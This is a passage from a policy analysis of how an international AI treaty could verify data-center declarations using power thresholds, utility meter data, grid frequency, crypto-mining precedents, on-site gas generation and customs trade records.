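| Threshold | H100s that fit below it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Could satellites find a site just below it? | Data centers above it, worldwide | Steady loads above it in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
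| 1 MW | 770 | 38 days | No | Roughly 1,300 to 30,000 | About 555 |
| 10 MW | 7,700 | 3.8 days | Perhaps | 335 to 1,325 in 2023, more now | Perhaps 250 |
| 20 MW | 15,400 | 1.9 days | Usually, if nobody hides it | No count; includes most hyperscale sites | Fewer than 250 |
| 100 MW | 77,000 | 9 hours | Usually, if nobody hides it | 110 to 225 in 2023, more now | Perhaps 60 |

A threshold of 100 MW would take little work to administer and would include many of the best-known AI data centers. But analysts can find most of the sites it would cover on their own, so the declarations would mainly add details about ownership and use. If sites used H100s, the threshold would correspond to a limit of 10^27 FLOP. But with chips as efficient as those projected for the last Omaha building, a site just under 100 MW could finish a run of that size in about ten weeks.

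Lowering the threshold to 20 MW would cover most of the big cloud companies' data centers while leaving out many of the smaller factories. Lowering it further, to 10 MW, would add fewer of these data centers, since three quarters of the American ones already exceed 25 MW. The main benefit of 10 MW is that it is close to the size at which satellites start to miss sites. States would then have to report nearly everything that satellites could find, and analysts could check most of the list against images.

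If the threshold were 1 MW, a site just under it would need more than a month to reach 10^24 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^25. But the list would include large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges, and the treaty body could check few of the entries using overhead imagery. At the OPCW's pace of 200 industrial inspections a year, inspectors would need 150 years to visit 30,000 sites once.

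### A rule with two tiers

The parties could require more detail about larger sites. Sites above 10 MW would need a full entry, with everything in the annex described earlier. Sites between 1 and 10 MW would need only a brief entry giving the location, owner, end user, capacity and main use. A national authority could copy most of the brief entry from an electricity contract, in far less than the nine hours that EIA allows for its survey.

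The 10 MW and 1 MW levels fit the evidence fairly well. 10 MW is near the smallest size satellites can detect, and 1 MW is about the smallest at which electricity records still help. 1 MW would also be the floor for the adding-up rule, so the brief entries would give the treaty body exactly the sites it needs to check whether one owner has split a large load into small ones.

Suppose a state splits a training run across the 20 data centers in Scher and Thiergart's example and declares none of them. With a single threshold of 10 MW, the state could say that each site was too small to report, and the treaty body would have to prove that the sites belonged together. With two tiers, each undeclared site would itself be a violation. If each omission independently had a 10% chance of being discovered in a year, a state hiding one site would have a 90% chance of avoiding discovery that year, while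 a state hiding 20 would have about a 12% chance.

That calculation assumes that each discovery is independent of the others. But one ministry might hide all 20 sites in the same way, and then they would all stay hidden or all be found together. The 10% is also only an example. Still, more sites mean more technicians, landlords and electricity bills, and the state would have to keep all of them consistent with its story.

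The lower tier would be less effective against a state that lies about a site's use. The state could list a 6 MW cluster as a cold-storage warehouse, which also draws power day and night, and a brief entry would contain little to contradict it. The treaty body would need the right to request a full entry for any lower-tier site. It could request one for sites with unusual cooling or an owner it could not identify, and for a random sample of the rest so that any site might be checked.

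Scher and Thiergart raise a more basic objection to making states report every data center above about 5 MW. They point out that the rule would cover the buildings that run governments' classified networks, and that most of the other data centers would have no AI chips. Any inspector who visited would end up counting chips, so Scher and Thiergart think it may be simpler to monitor the chips from the start.

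This is a good argument against inspecting every site on a long list, but a weaker one against having the list. The list would not depend on chip records, and in the lower tier it would seldom lead to a visit. Secrecy is still a problem, and a lower threshold makes it worse because it covers more military and intelligence sites.

The parties could also phase in the tiers. The notes to the MIRI draft describe a version for chips, in which states would declare and centralize clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. According to the notes, this would give governments more chances to hide their smaller clusters. That risk would be smaller for electrical connections, which are harder to move than chips, but a state could use the delay to alter its records of them.

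No published draft found so far contains a rule of this kind. Added to the illustrative clause, it might read:

> 6. The declaration threshold is 10 MW. It shall halve every 18 months until it reaches 1 MW, and the treaty body may bring a reduction forward if chips improve faster than expected. Each year a Party shall also report the location, owner, end user, capacity and main use of every site between 1 MW and the threshold, and shall submit a full entry for any such site if the treaty body asks.

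Under this schedule, the upper tier's threshold would fall to the lower tier's 1 MW after about five years. Every site above 1 MW, perhaps 30,000 or more, would then have to file a full entry, and lowering the threshold further would bring in ordinary shops and offices. If the threshold also had to fall to account for better algorithms, it would reach 1 MW in less than 18 months. A power threshold can therefore be useful for a few years at most before the clusters that matter become too small for it to cover, and the parties would have to use that time to get chip tracking working.

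## Checking declarations against utility data

A government could leave a site off its list of large connections, or list an AI cluster as a cold-storage warehouse. Utility records can help expose both. Inspectors would look for omissions by comparing the declarations with the utility's own list of large customers, and would check a site's stated use by looking at when and how it draws power. Neither check would help much if the utility could easily falsify its records.

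### Records the power system keeps anyway

Utilities and grid operators keep six kinds of record that would be useful to an inspector.

| Record | Who has a copy | What it shows | What a forger would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection agreement | Customer, grid operator, sometimes a regulator | Connection capacity and start date | Replace every copy and the engineering studies behind it |
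| Transformer rating | Site owner, utility, manufacturer | The most power the equipment can carry | Change the plate on the tank and the manufacturer's test report |
| Meter readings | Utility or a metering company, often the customer | Power use every 15 or 30 minutes | Explain the gap this leaves in the local totals |
| Bills and payments | Utility, customer, bank | Energy used and highest demand | Alter the accounts of all three |
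| Control-room measurements | Grid operator, and neighboring operators at the borders | Power flows and voltages every few seconds | Alter many readings that physical laws connect |
| Planning forecasts | Utility, grid operator, regulator | Load expected in future years | Rewrite the studies that justified new lines |

One official could probably change any single record, but keeping all the records consistent is harder. Suppose a utility wants to hide a 10 MW data center at a substation that carries 300 MW. If it deletes the site's meter from its files, 10 MW of the substation's output is unaccounted for. The utility could record the difference as line losses, but if losses were normally 2%, they would rise from 6 MW to 16 MW. It could invent twenty customers who use half a megawatt each, but inspectors could ask to visit them. The utility's safest option is to keep the meter, send real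 bills and record the customer as something other than a data center.

Control-room measurements are the hardest to forge. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused data centers to switch about 3,800 MW to backup power. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) charts the half hour around the fault using PJM's total load, the grid's frequency, the voltage at 22 places, and the flows to and from neighboring grids. Neighboring operators also measure those flows, so a forger would need their help too.

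A 10 MW site leaves a far smaller trace, and large totals are never exact. According to PJM, the local utility, Dominion, reported that the data centers disconnected in two waves of 2,970 MW and 1,099 MW, for a total of 4,069 MW. But PJM's total load fell by only 3,779 MW. Some sites may have reconnected between the waves, or other customers may have used more power. The 290 MW difference is enough to run about 220,000 H100s.

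### The energy balance

Engineers can test whether a list of meters is complete by comparing the power that enters an area with the power its customers use:

> unexplained power = supply − losses − metered use

Supply is all the power that flows into the area or comes from power stations inside it. Losses, which utilities usually estimate, are the power that lines and transformers turn into heat. Metered use is the sum of all customers' meter readings. With perfect data, subtracting losses and metered use from supply would leave zero unless someone was taking power without a meter. In practice, the remainder also reflects faulty meters, unmetered street lights and errors in the loss estimate.

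In a region that receives 20 GW, engineers might estimate losses at 6% of supply, or 1,200 MW, give or take one percentage point. That margin is 200 MW, so an unmetered 200 MW data center could go undetected. At a substation that carries 300 MW, the lines are shorter and engineers can measure more of the flows directly. An error of 0.5% there is 1.5 MW, so a missing 10 MW would be obvious.

The same calculation works for a whole country. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) puts average U.S. electricity demand at about 450,000 MW.

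| Area | Supply | Assumed error | Power that could go unnoticed | H100s it could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 450,000 MW | 1% | 4,500 MW | 3.5 million |
| Region | 20,000 MW | 1% | 200 MW | 154,000 |
| Substation | 300 MW | 0.5% | 1.5 MW | 1,150 |

Inspectors therefore cannot find a single site from national totals, but they can from local measurements. If those measurements have an error of 0.5%, inspectors could notice an unmetered 10 MW site in an area that uses up to 2,000 MW, or a 1 MW site in an area that uses up to 200 MW. Dividing the United States into areas that each use 300 MW would require about 1,500 balances. Utilities could calculate these automatically, and inspectors could check a sample.

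An earlier accident in Virginia shows how much more detail local records give than system-wide data. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how a line fault there in July 2024 made data centers drop about 1,500 MW of load at nearly the same time. The drop appeared as one large dip on a chart of the whole system. Engineers with local data traced it to 25 to 30 substations and about 60 separate data center loads, the smallest of which lost 2 MW, according to Bauer's *Data Center Event* (2025).

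Scher and Thiergart's example of a divided training run uses 6 MW clusters. An unmetered cluster of that size would be noticeable to anyone who had the 300 MW substation's data, because 6 MW is four times the error there. Scher and Thiergart think each cluster is probably too small to find by its power use, which is true when looking at regional totals.

Comparing a substation with its own past makes the test more sensitive. A meter that always reads 0.5% too high distorts every month's balance by the same proportion. If an unmetered 5 MW load then starts up, the unexplained power rises by 5 MW and stays there. The owner could make the increase harder to spot by adding servers slowly, but that would leave expensive chips idle.

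The energy balance finds only unmetered power, so it misses a data center that pays its bills but is listed as a cold-storage warehouse. The balance can show that the utility's customer list is complete, but someone then has to match every large customer with a declaration and ask about any declaration that is missing or looks wrong.

No published treaty draft found so far spells out a right to this data. Added to the illustrative clause, it might read:

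> 7. Each Party shall ensure that grid operators keep meter readings and substation measurements for at least five years. If the treaty body asks, the Party shall provide the readings for any declared site, and the energy balance of any substation together with the name of every customer above 1 MW.

### What a data center's load looks like

Once inspectors have a list of large customers, they can look for data centers among them, usually by checking for a steady load. Engineers measure steadiness with the load factor, which is a site's average power divided by its peak. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) gives load factors of 98.7% for a data center that trains models, 92.3% for one that runs finished models for users, and 95.4% for a mixture. These figures come from artificial daily profiles, and real sites are probably less steady.

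Training keeps thousands of chips close to full power for days or months. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that demand from users varies with the time of day and the day of the week. A site with a 100 MW peak would average nearly 99 MW if it trained models and about 92 MW if it served users. An inspector who already knew that a site was an AI data center could use hourly readings to tell whether it was training models or serving users.

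Utility data is much less useful for identifying an AI site in the first place. Aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a steady 10 MW load does not show that a site is used for AI. A flat load can rule out offices and schools, which use much less power at night. Utility data is more useful when combined with satellite images, because a building that looks like an ordinary warehouse may use far more power than a warehouse needs.

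Cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, but they often stop when power is expensive. The Texas grid operator has a program that pays large users to cut their demand at busy times, and miners are major participants, according to the EIA. A company training an AI model has more reason to keep running, since its chips cost far more than the electricity. If a declared mine stopped pausing at these times, inspectors would have reason to ask whether the operator had changed its machines. An AI operator that knew this could keep pausing to pass as a mine.

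How a site responds to grid faults may offer another clue. In the 2024 accident, many data centers had controls that moved the whole site to backup power after about three voltage dips in a minute, and the site stayed there until someone switched it back by hand. A site declared as a warehouse that did the same would deserve a visit. But hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can also drop off the grid after faults, and an operator can change the control settings. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) also points out that a site that cuts its computing work can look the same at the grid connection as one that moves to backup power.

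#### Detecting training from second to second

During AI training, chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, and power falls by around 30% during each pause. Billing meters are too slow to record this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect it. Their method, borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, tracks the cycle as it speeds up and slows down.

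The meter has to take at least two readings a second. With five minutes of simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs and gave false alarms in 1% of cases with no training run. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the results for a whole day into one test, which gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

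They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, but only extreme variation in the amount of computation between pauses worked well. The best version hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day of data still exposed 87% of the runs. It also made training less efficient. In an experiment with a very small model, getting the same result took 93% more computation.

Kimpson and colleagues compare their work with two other studies from 2026, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, which took measurements much closer to the chips.

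| Study | Measurement | Result without disguise | Result against disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in a chip's power cables, with a 10 MHz probe | 97% accuracy | Works against many disguises, but not all |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own counters, once a second | 98.2% accuracy | 43 to 87% on the hardest workloads |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a whole site | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | 87% detected in a day against the best disguise |

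All three studies concern known computing equipment. None tested whether meter readings can be used to distinguish a data center from a paper mill, as a search for undeclared sites would require. The facility-level method also needs real-world testing, because other repetitive work, including large batches of requests to a finished model, may have a similar rhythm. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out that rhythm, and some operators may install them to benefit the grid. Inspectors could then place a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

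Even a good meter provides little evidence of how much computing a site has done. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expected that inspectors could reasonably estimate a data center's operations from its energy use, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. Newer measurements are less encouraging. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, looked for the most computation that an operator of A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, could hide while keeping the power reading plausible.

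In the worst case, the power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity at the declared type of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster type. The operator controls the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed, all of which affect the energy used per operation. With the strictest additional checks, including rerunning the declared work, the amount of hidden work that could not be ruled out fell to about 6%. An electricity declaration is therefore better for finding a site than for enforcing a limit on training.

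### Cryptocurrency mining as a real test

Governments have already searched for large numbers of unreported computers that use a lot of electricity, such as those that mine Bitcoin. Miners often keep their machines in shipping containers, which they can move to wherever power is cheap. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) tried to list every Bitcoin mine in the United States before attempting a survey in early 2024.

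It identified 137 mines and found the maximum power use of 101 of them, totaling 10,275 MW, or 2.3% of average American demand. It had both the location and the capacity for only 52. The 101 mines averaged just over 100 MW each, so the list probably left out many smaller ones.

EIA found these sites through trade publications, company financial reports, news articles, internet searches and miners' replies to letters from members of Congress, not by analyzing electricity use. In a few cases, press articles and company reports led it to power stations whose data it already had, and that data confirmed what the articles had said. At five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, generation rose sharply from 2021, when miners moved in, and the plants used a growing share of their output on site.

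EIA also could not work out how much it had missed. It multiplied a global estimate from the University of Cambridge by the American share of mining and got between 25 and 91 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 2,900 to 10,400 MW. The two ends differ by about 7,500 MW, several times the power used by the largest AI data center. Electricity use is easier to estimate for bitcoin than for AI, because anyone can estimate the bitcoin network's total computing speed from public data, and no comparable running total exists for AI. More than two years later, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed better tracking of the size of mining sites as something the federal government could do.

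Most of these companies were not hiding, and many had published their capacity for investors. Even so, EIA, which did not have customers' meter data, could not find the capacity of 36 sites it knew about. The American experience therefore shows the limits of searching public sources, but it gives little evidence of what a utility could find.

Malaysia is a better test of that. Its national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises that had used electricity illegally to mine cryptocurrency between 2020 and August 2025. Eng's *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* reports that, according to a ministry's answer to Parliament, the thefts cost the company 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion). The loss averages about $80,000 per site.

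If electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the stolen power averaged about 220 MW over the whole period. One large AI data center can use that much, but here it was spread over nearly 14,000 buildings. Substation balances can detect loads of this kind only when several are on the same local network, or when the utility also measures individual lines.

Tenaga's response included smart-meter monitoring and an internal database of suspects, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). The database lists the owners and tenants of suspected premises as well as the addresses, which should help the company recognize people who move to a new building. DW reported that police, energy regulators and anti-corruption officials also carried out joint raids.

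This is good evidence that a utility can find small, hidden computing sites if it wants to. But nobody knows how many it missed, since the figures include only the mines it found. The miners were also stealing power, which caused unexplained losses and gave the utility a strong financial reason to look. A secret AI cluster could avoid both problems by paying its bills. If the government had ordered the utility to protect the cluster, the utility could even use the same database to help conceal it.

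China's experience suggests that a ban does not remove every cryptocurrency mining site. The government cracked down on mining in 2021 and much of the industry moved to the United States, but EIA noted reports that some mining might still be going on in China.

### Checks that need no help from the utility

Foreign governments can also look for signs of undeclared electricity use without seeing any utility's records, for example by comparing a country's official economic output with its energy use. *China's Economic Data* (Owyang and Shell, 2017) discusses a well-known example from the economist Thomas Rawski. Official figures showed China's economy growing by 24.7% between 1997 and 2000 while its energy use fell by 12.8%. Energy use per unit of output would have had to fall by 30%, which seemed unlikely in an industrializing country.

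Wasil and colleagues cite this as a precedent for finding data centers through energy use, but it is a weak one. Economists were comparing two official figures and arguing about a gap of tens of percent. Greater efficiency or a shift from factories to services could have explained part of the gap, and Owyang and Shell concluded that accusations of falsification were probably misplaced. China now generates an average of about 1,200 GW, judging by Epoch AI's figures. Even a 1% discrepancy would be 12 GW, more than ten times the power of the largest known AI site, and would still have many possible ordinary explanations.

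More sophisticated statistics do not solve this problem. *A Blind Source Separation Framework to Monitor Sectoral Power Demand* (2025) describes a way to divide a country's total electricity demand among sectors such as households and industry. The method might show that business use was growing faster than the government admitted, but it would not show where the growth was happening.

Measuring the grid's frequency is more direct. Generators across eastern North America turn in step and produce current at close to 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. When a large load suddenly disconnects, they speed up slightly, and a sensor anywhere on the same grid can detect the change. *Measurement-Based Assessment of Decadal Inertia and Primary Frequency Response Trends* (Dulal, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) used a network of such sensors across the continent. The sensors connect to local distribution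 lines, so a foreign embassy could probably run one.

The two accidents in Virginia show how sensitive this method is. The loss of about 1,500 MW in 2024 raised the frequency to 60.047 Hz, and the loss of 3,800 MW in 2026 raised it to 60.092 Hz. If the frequency was at exactly 60 Hz before each accident, losing 100 MW would raise it by only 0.002 or 0.003 Hz, which is less than its normal variation. For one of their trends, Dulal and colleagues used only events that began with the frequency more than 0.01 Hz below target and involved more than 800 MW, because results from smaller events were too scattered. Their cutoff is not a strict limit on detection, but in a grid of this size an outside observer could probably recognize only losses of at least several hundred megawatts.

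The method works better on small grids, where the same loss causes a bigger change. Irish grid operators have documented sudden data center losses of 74, 204, 321 and 387 MW, according to Utility Dive. But they had their own records, and an outside observer would have had more trouble with the smallest loss.

Frequency also reveals only rapid changes. If a data center adds servers over several months, power stations adjust to the extra load and the frequency stays near its target. The once-a-second rhythm of training might reveal the data center anyway. Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) found that, in simulations of the western American grid, this rhythm could make the frequency oscillate over a wide area. On a real grid with many data centers, an observer would still have to separate their rhythms and trace each one to its source.

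Outside sensors may be more useful for testing whether a grid operator is honest. Suppose an operator on a grid like the eastern American one reports that a fault disconnected 500 MW of factories, but foreign sensors record a rise of 0.047 Hz. The 2024 accident suggests that the real loss was closer to 1,500 MW. The sensors could not show what the missing 1,000 MW was, but the treaty body would have good reason to ask for the substation records from that day.

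## Checking declarations against trade data, including for sites with their own power

Utility records contain little about a site that makes its own electricity. Power that goes straight from a gas turbine to a server hall appears on neither side of the energy balance. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues listed placing a data center at a power plant among the ways to evade energy monitoring. Companies now commonly do this for business reasons. To check these sites, the treaty body would need records from the companies and customs offices that handle generators, transformers and chips.

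### Data centers with their own power stations

Developers build their own power plants mainly to save time. Connecting to the American grid can take up to a decade, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, opening a 100 MW site two years early would bring in at least $2 billion.

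Several organizations count these projects. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) gives a worldwide total from the research group BloombergNEF, and EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) gives a later one. Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* gives the American count by Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks power plants. Newsroom America uses Cleanview's figures.

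| Reported by | Month in 2026 | Area | Planned gas capacity | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | March | World | 114 GW | – | 2 GW |
| Martos | August | United States | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | – |
| Newsroom America | October | United States | 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |
| EconoTimes | November | World | 181 GW, of which 165 GW in the US | – | – |

Much of the planned capacity may never be built. In Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026), Martos said it was "nearly impossible nowadays to guess" which proposals were realistic. The analytics firm Enverus forecasts more cautiously that on-site plants will supply 22.5 GW of new American data center demand between 2026 and 2030 (Haubert, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*, 2026). That would still be about 36% of the total added.

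The plants already running are large enough to matter to a treaty. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reported that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June. After allowing for cooling and other overheads, 4.9 GW could run roughly 2.5 million H100s.

Some of these sites have no grid connection. Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Amazon plans a campus in Pecos County, Texas, with 35 gas turbines producing up to 7.65 GW and no link to the Texas grid, at least at first. In Virginia, the developer Vantage has run a data center entirely on eight turbines since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The local utility could not connect the site for years, so Vantage trucked in the turbines.

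Cleanview finds on-site power plants through air permits, company filings, county site plans and satellite images. These sources can reveal projects that journalists miss. One of the largest such plants in the country, at a Novva data center in West Jordan, Utah, began operating with almost no media attention.

### The turbines at Southaven

Gas turbines that power a data center can sometimes run without an air permit. xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX, trains its Grok models at Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The grid could not deliver enough power in time, so the company installed mobile gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi had decided that portable equipment could run for up to a year without an air permit.

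In January 2026 xAI said it was running 27 turbines without permits. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reported in July that there were 59, according to emails between regulators and the company's representatives. Gaffney reports that Mississippi regulators had counted 69 by the same month, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW. The company argues that it needs no permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April, and Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reported that a judge had refused to dismiss the case.

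The turbines at xAI's two sites were hard to miss, but it was unclear how many there were and which rules applied to them. Neighbors compare the noise to jet engines, and satellite images commissioned by Cleanview showed nearly 60 turbines across the two sites.

A treaty would have the same problem. The illustrative clause counts power from all sources, but one of the events that starts its 30-day deadline is the issuing of a permit for on-site generation. At Southaven the turbines ran without permits, so that event would have come too late. It would be safer to start the deadline when the first generator is delivered. The clause also needs a rule for sites that cross borders. If the line between Mississippi and Tennessee were a national border, one country would have the turbines and the other the servers, and both should have to declare the whole site.

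In June the US Department of Justice sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that shutting down the power source would threaten AI innovation and national security. A government that takes this view of a site may not be strict about the site's paperwork.

### A bill to move data centers off the grid

The *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (GRID Act), which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in February 2026, would require private data centers of 20 MW or more to use off-grid power. Davidson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would force data centers to find own power sources*, called it the first bipartisan proposal in this Congress to rein in AI infrastructure.

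Starting 180 days after the bill became law, new data centers would have to get all their energy, including backup power, from sources separate from the grid. Existing ones could stay connected for up to ten years if they obtained a yearly certificate that they did not raise other customers' electricity rates. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

Congress is unlikely to pass the bill soon. In *Senate roadblock sparks new competition over data center bills*, Portuondo, Davidson and Acharya (2026) reported in September that its sponsors were still asking for a committee hearing. Like the other Senate bills, it will lapse in January unless it passes before then.

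If a later Congress enacted the same rules, electric utilities would gradually lose their records of large private data centers. Other records would replace some of them, since the bill would make companies publish their land purchases for data centers and their agreements with utilities, a term that may include gas and water suppliers. Gas meters could be especially useful because turbines with the capacity of the Southaven plant, at 35% efficiency, would burn about 400 million cubic feet of gas a day at full output, and the pipeline company would know where it went.

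The bill exempts data centers that belong to major federal agencies or that contractors run for them. A treaty could not copy this exemption or the EU's exemption for defense sites.

### What customs offices record

When equipment crosses a border, customs offices on both sides normally record it. Most countries classify goods with the Harmonized System, a set of six-digit codes maintained by the World Customs Organization. Some codes separate equipment by size.

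| Equipment | Main codes | Size classes | Leading makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-filled transformers | 8504.21 to 8504.23 | Up to 650 kVA; up to 10 MVA; above 10 MVA | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, HD Hyundai Electric, TBEA |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | 8535.21, 8535.29 | Below 72.5 kV; 72.5 kV and above | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova |
| Gas turbines | 8411.81, 8411.82 | Up to 5 MW; above 5 MW | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi |
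| Diesel generator sets | 8502.11 to 8502.13 | Up to 75 kVA; up to 375 kVA; above 375 kVA | Caterpillar, Cummins, Rolls-Royce |
| Gas-engine generator sets | 8502.20 | None | Jenbacher, Caterpillar, Wärtsilä |
| Chillers | 8418.69 | None | Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls, Daikin |
| Servers | 8471.50 | None | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro |
| AI chips | 8542.31; often 8473.30 or 8471.80 on a board | None | Nvidia as designer, TSMC as manufacturer |

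The trade codes for transformers fit a declaration rule best. Their largest class, above 10 MVA, begins almost exactly at the proposed threshold of 10 MW. This match would last only 18 months, because the threshold would then fall to 5 MW, and the next class down includes transformers for shopping centers and small factories.

The other codes are much broader. A 6 MW turbine for a paper mill has the same code as a 500 MW turbine for a power station. A turbine shipped already attached to its generator has a different code, 8502.39. The server code covers ordinary desktop computers too. Analysts can use prices to tell them apart, since a server with eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, but an importer can misstate a price.

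Gas engines, whose trade codes have no size classes, are becoming more important. The three leading turbine makers have backlogs of several years, and Martos reports that developers are turning to engines and to smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* describes Oracle's order for 2.3 GW of generators built on Jenbacher gas engines. Oracle also ordered fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which committed to powering an entire data center within 90 days. Neither the turbine codes nor the engine codes cover fuel cells.

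Governments can make customs codes more precise without waiting for the World Customs Organization, which revises them about every five years. The American schedule, for example, uses ten-digit codes and puts transformers above 100 MVA in a separate class. The parties to a treaty could agree on extra digits for AI servers and large gas engines. They could also ask manufacturers about their orders. Three companies make most of the world's large turbines, and their order books probably list the buyer, rating and delivery address.

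### Comparing exports with declared connections

Mirror statistics compare what one country reports exporting with what its partner reports importing. Suppose that over three years a country's trading partners report sending it 60 transformers above 10 MVA, with a combined rating of 6,000 MVA, but the country reports importing only 55. Three of the missing five were still at sea when the period ended, and the other two went on to a neighboring country, so the first comparison shows nothing suspicious.

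After subtracting the capacity of transformers that went to other uses from the 6,000 MVA, the treaty body can compare the remainder with the large connections the country has declared. This example assumes the country makes no large transformers of its own.

| Item | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Partners' reported exports | 6,000 MVA |
| Sent on to the neighboring country | −200 MVA |
| At sea, in storage or awaiting installation | −900 MVA |
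| Replacements for old transformers | −1,400 MVA |
| New power plants | −1,200 MVA |
| New substations on the public grid | −900 MVA |
| Declared large connections, with spares | −800 MVA |
| Unexplained | 600 MVA |

The remaining 600 MVA could be three 200 MVA transformers at an undeclared site. With one kept as a spare, they could supply about 400 MW, enough for 300,000 H100s, not counting the power for cooling. The 600 MVA could also be an error, because nothing would be left over if replacements took 2,000 MVA rather than 1,400.

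Real customs data would make the result less certain. It usually includes a transformer's weight and value but not its rating. Large transformers weigh very roughly one tonne per MVA, but the ratio can vary by a factor of two or more between designs. A transformer may also wait a year between arrival and energization, so a single year's figures would be much less reliable than a three-year total.

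The treaty body could learn more by asking where each of the 60 transformers is. Each should have a serial number on its plate. If the country could show inspectors only 57, the treaty body would know which three were missing and would no longer need the estimate for replacements.

Transformer records are less useful for a site with its own power. Generators often produce electricity at a voltage low enough to send straight to the buildings, so the site may not need a transformer above 10 MVA. For these sites, the treaty body would have to make the same comparison with turbines and generator sets, subtracting those used in public power stations, factories and hospitals.

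### How well treaty bodies have checked trade

The Additional Protocol already requires reports on individual exports. Under the IAEA's reporting guidelines, the exporting state should identify each item by details such as its maker and serial number, name the organization that will use it, and give the address. The state has 60 days after the end of each quarter to report. The importing state confirms a delivery only if the IAEA asks, and then has 60 days to respond. If the goods never arrived, it enters "not received".

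This timetable would be slow for AI. The agency might not hear about equipment shipped on 1 January until 30 May. If it asked the importing state for confirmation that day, the answer could come at the end of July. By then, a data center with fuel cells delivered on Bloom's 90-day schedule could have been running for almost four months.

The IAEA also uses customs statistics, commercial shipping databases and tips from companies about suspicious orders. It created a unit to analyze nuclear trade after Libya gave up a secret weapons program in 2003. Libya had bought much of its equipment from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which routine trade reports had not revealed. American and British intelligence exposed a shipment of Malaysian-made centrifuge parts bound for Libya and had the ship diverted to Italy. The agency does not seem to have published figures on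 how often its trade analysis has since found undeclared activity.

The best figures on discrepancies come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which 70% of reportable transfers did not match in 2024. At that rate, 42 of the 60 transformers in the example would have conflicting records. The Convention's members agreed in 2008 on what counts as an import or an export, partly to reduce these mismatches, so a common definition has not been enough.

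Transformers should be easier to match than chemicals, because each one has a serial number and usually stays in one place for decades. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states report yearly national totals for each chemical and trading partner, and one late shipment can make the importer's and exporter's totals disagree. Turbines on trailers and rented generators are harder to follow than transformers, because their owners can move them without creating a new customs record.

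Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs data to look for surges in chip imports that known data centers cannot account for. Their precedent is Blue Lantern, an American program in which officials check buyers of defense equipment before and after delivery. Blue Lantern is good evidence that officials can check individual transactions, but it does not show whether analysts can find a hidden site from import totals.

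Mirror statistics have worked better for detecting re-exports. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so analysts used its trading partners' figures instead. They found that European exports to Kyrgyzstan and Armenia had risen far beyond what those countries could plausibly use, a sign that sanctioned goods were being sent on to Russia. Analysts could identify the route and the type of goods from these figures, but not which Russian factory received them.

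### Counting chips by owner

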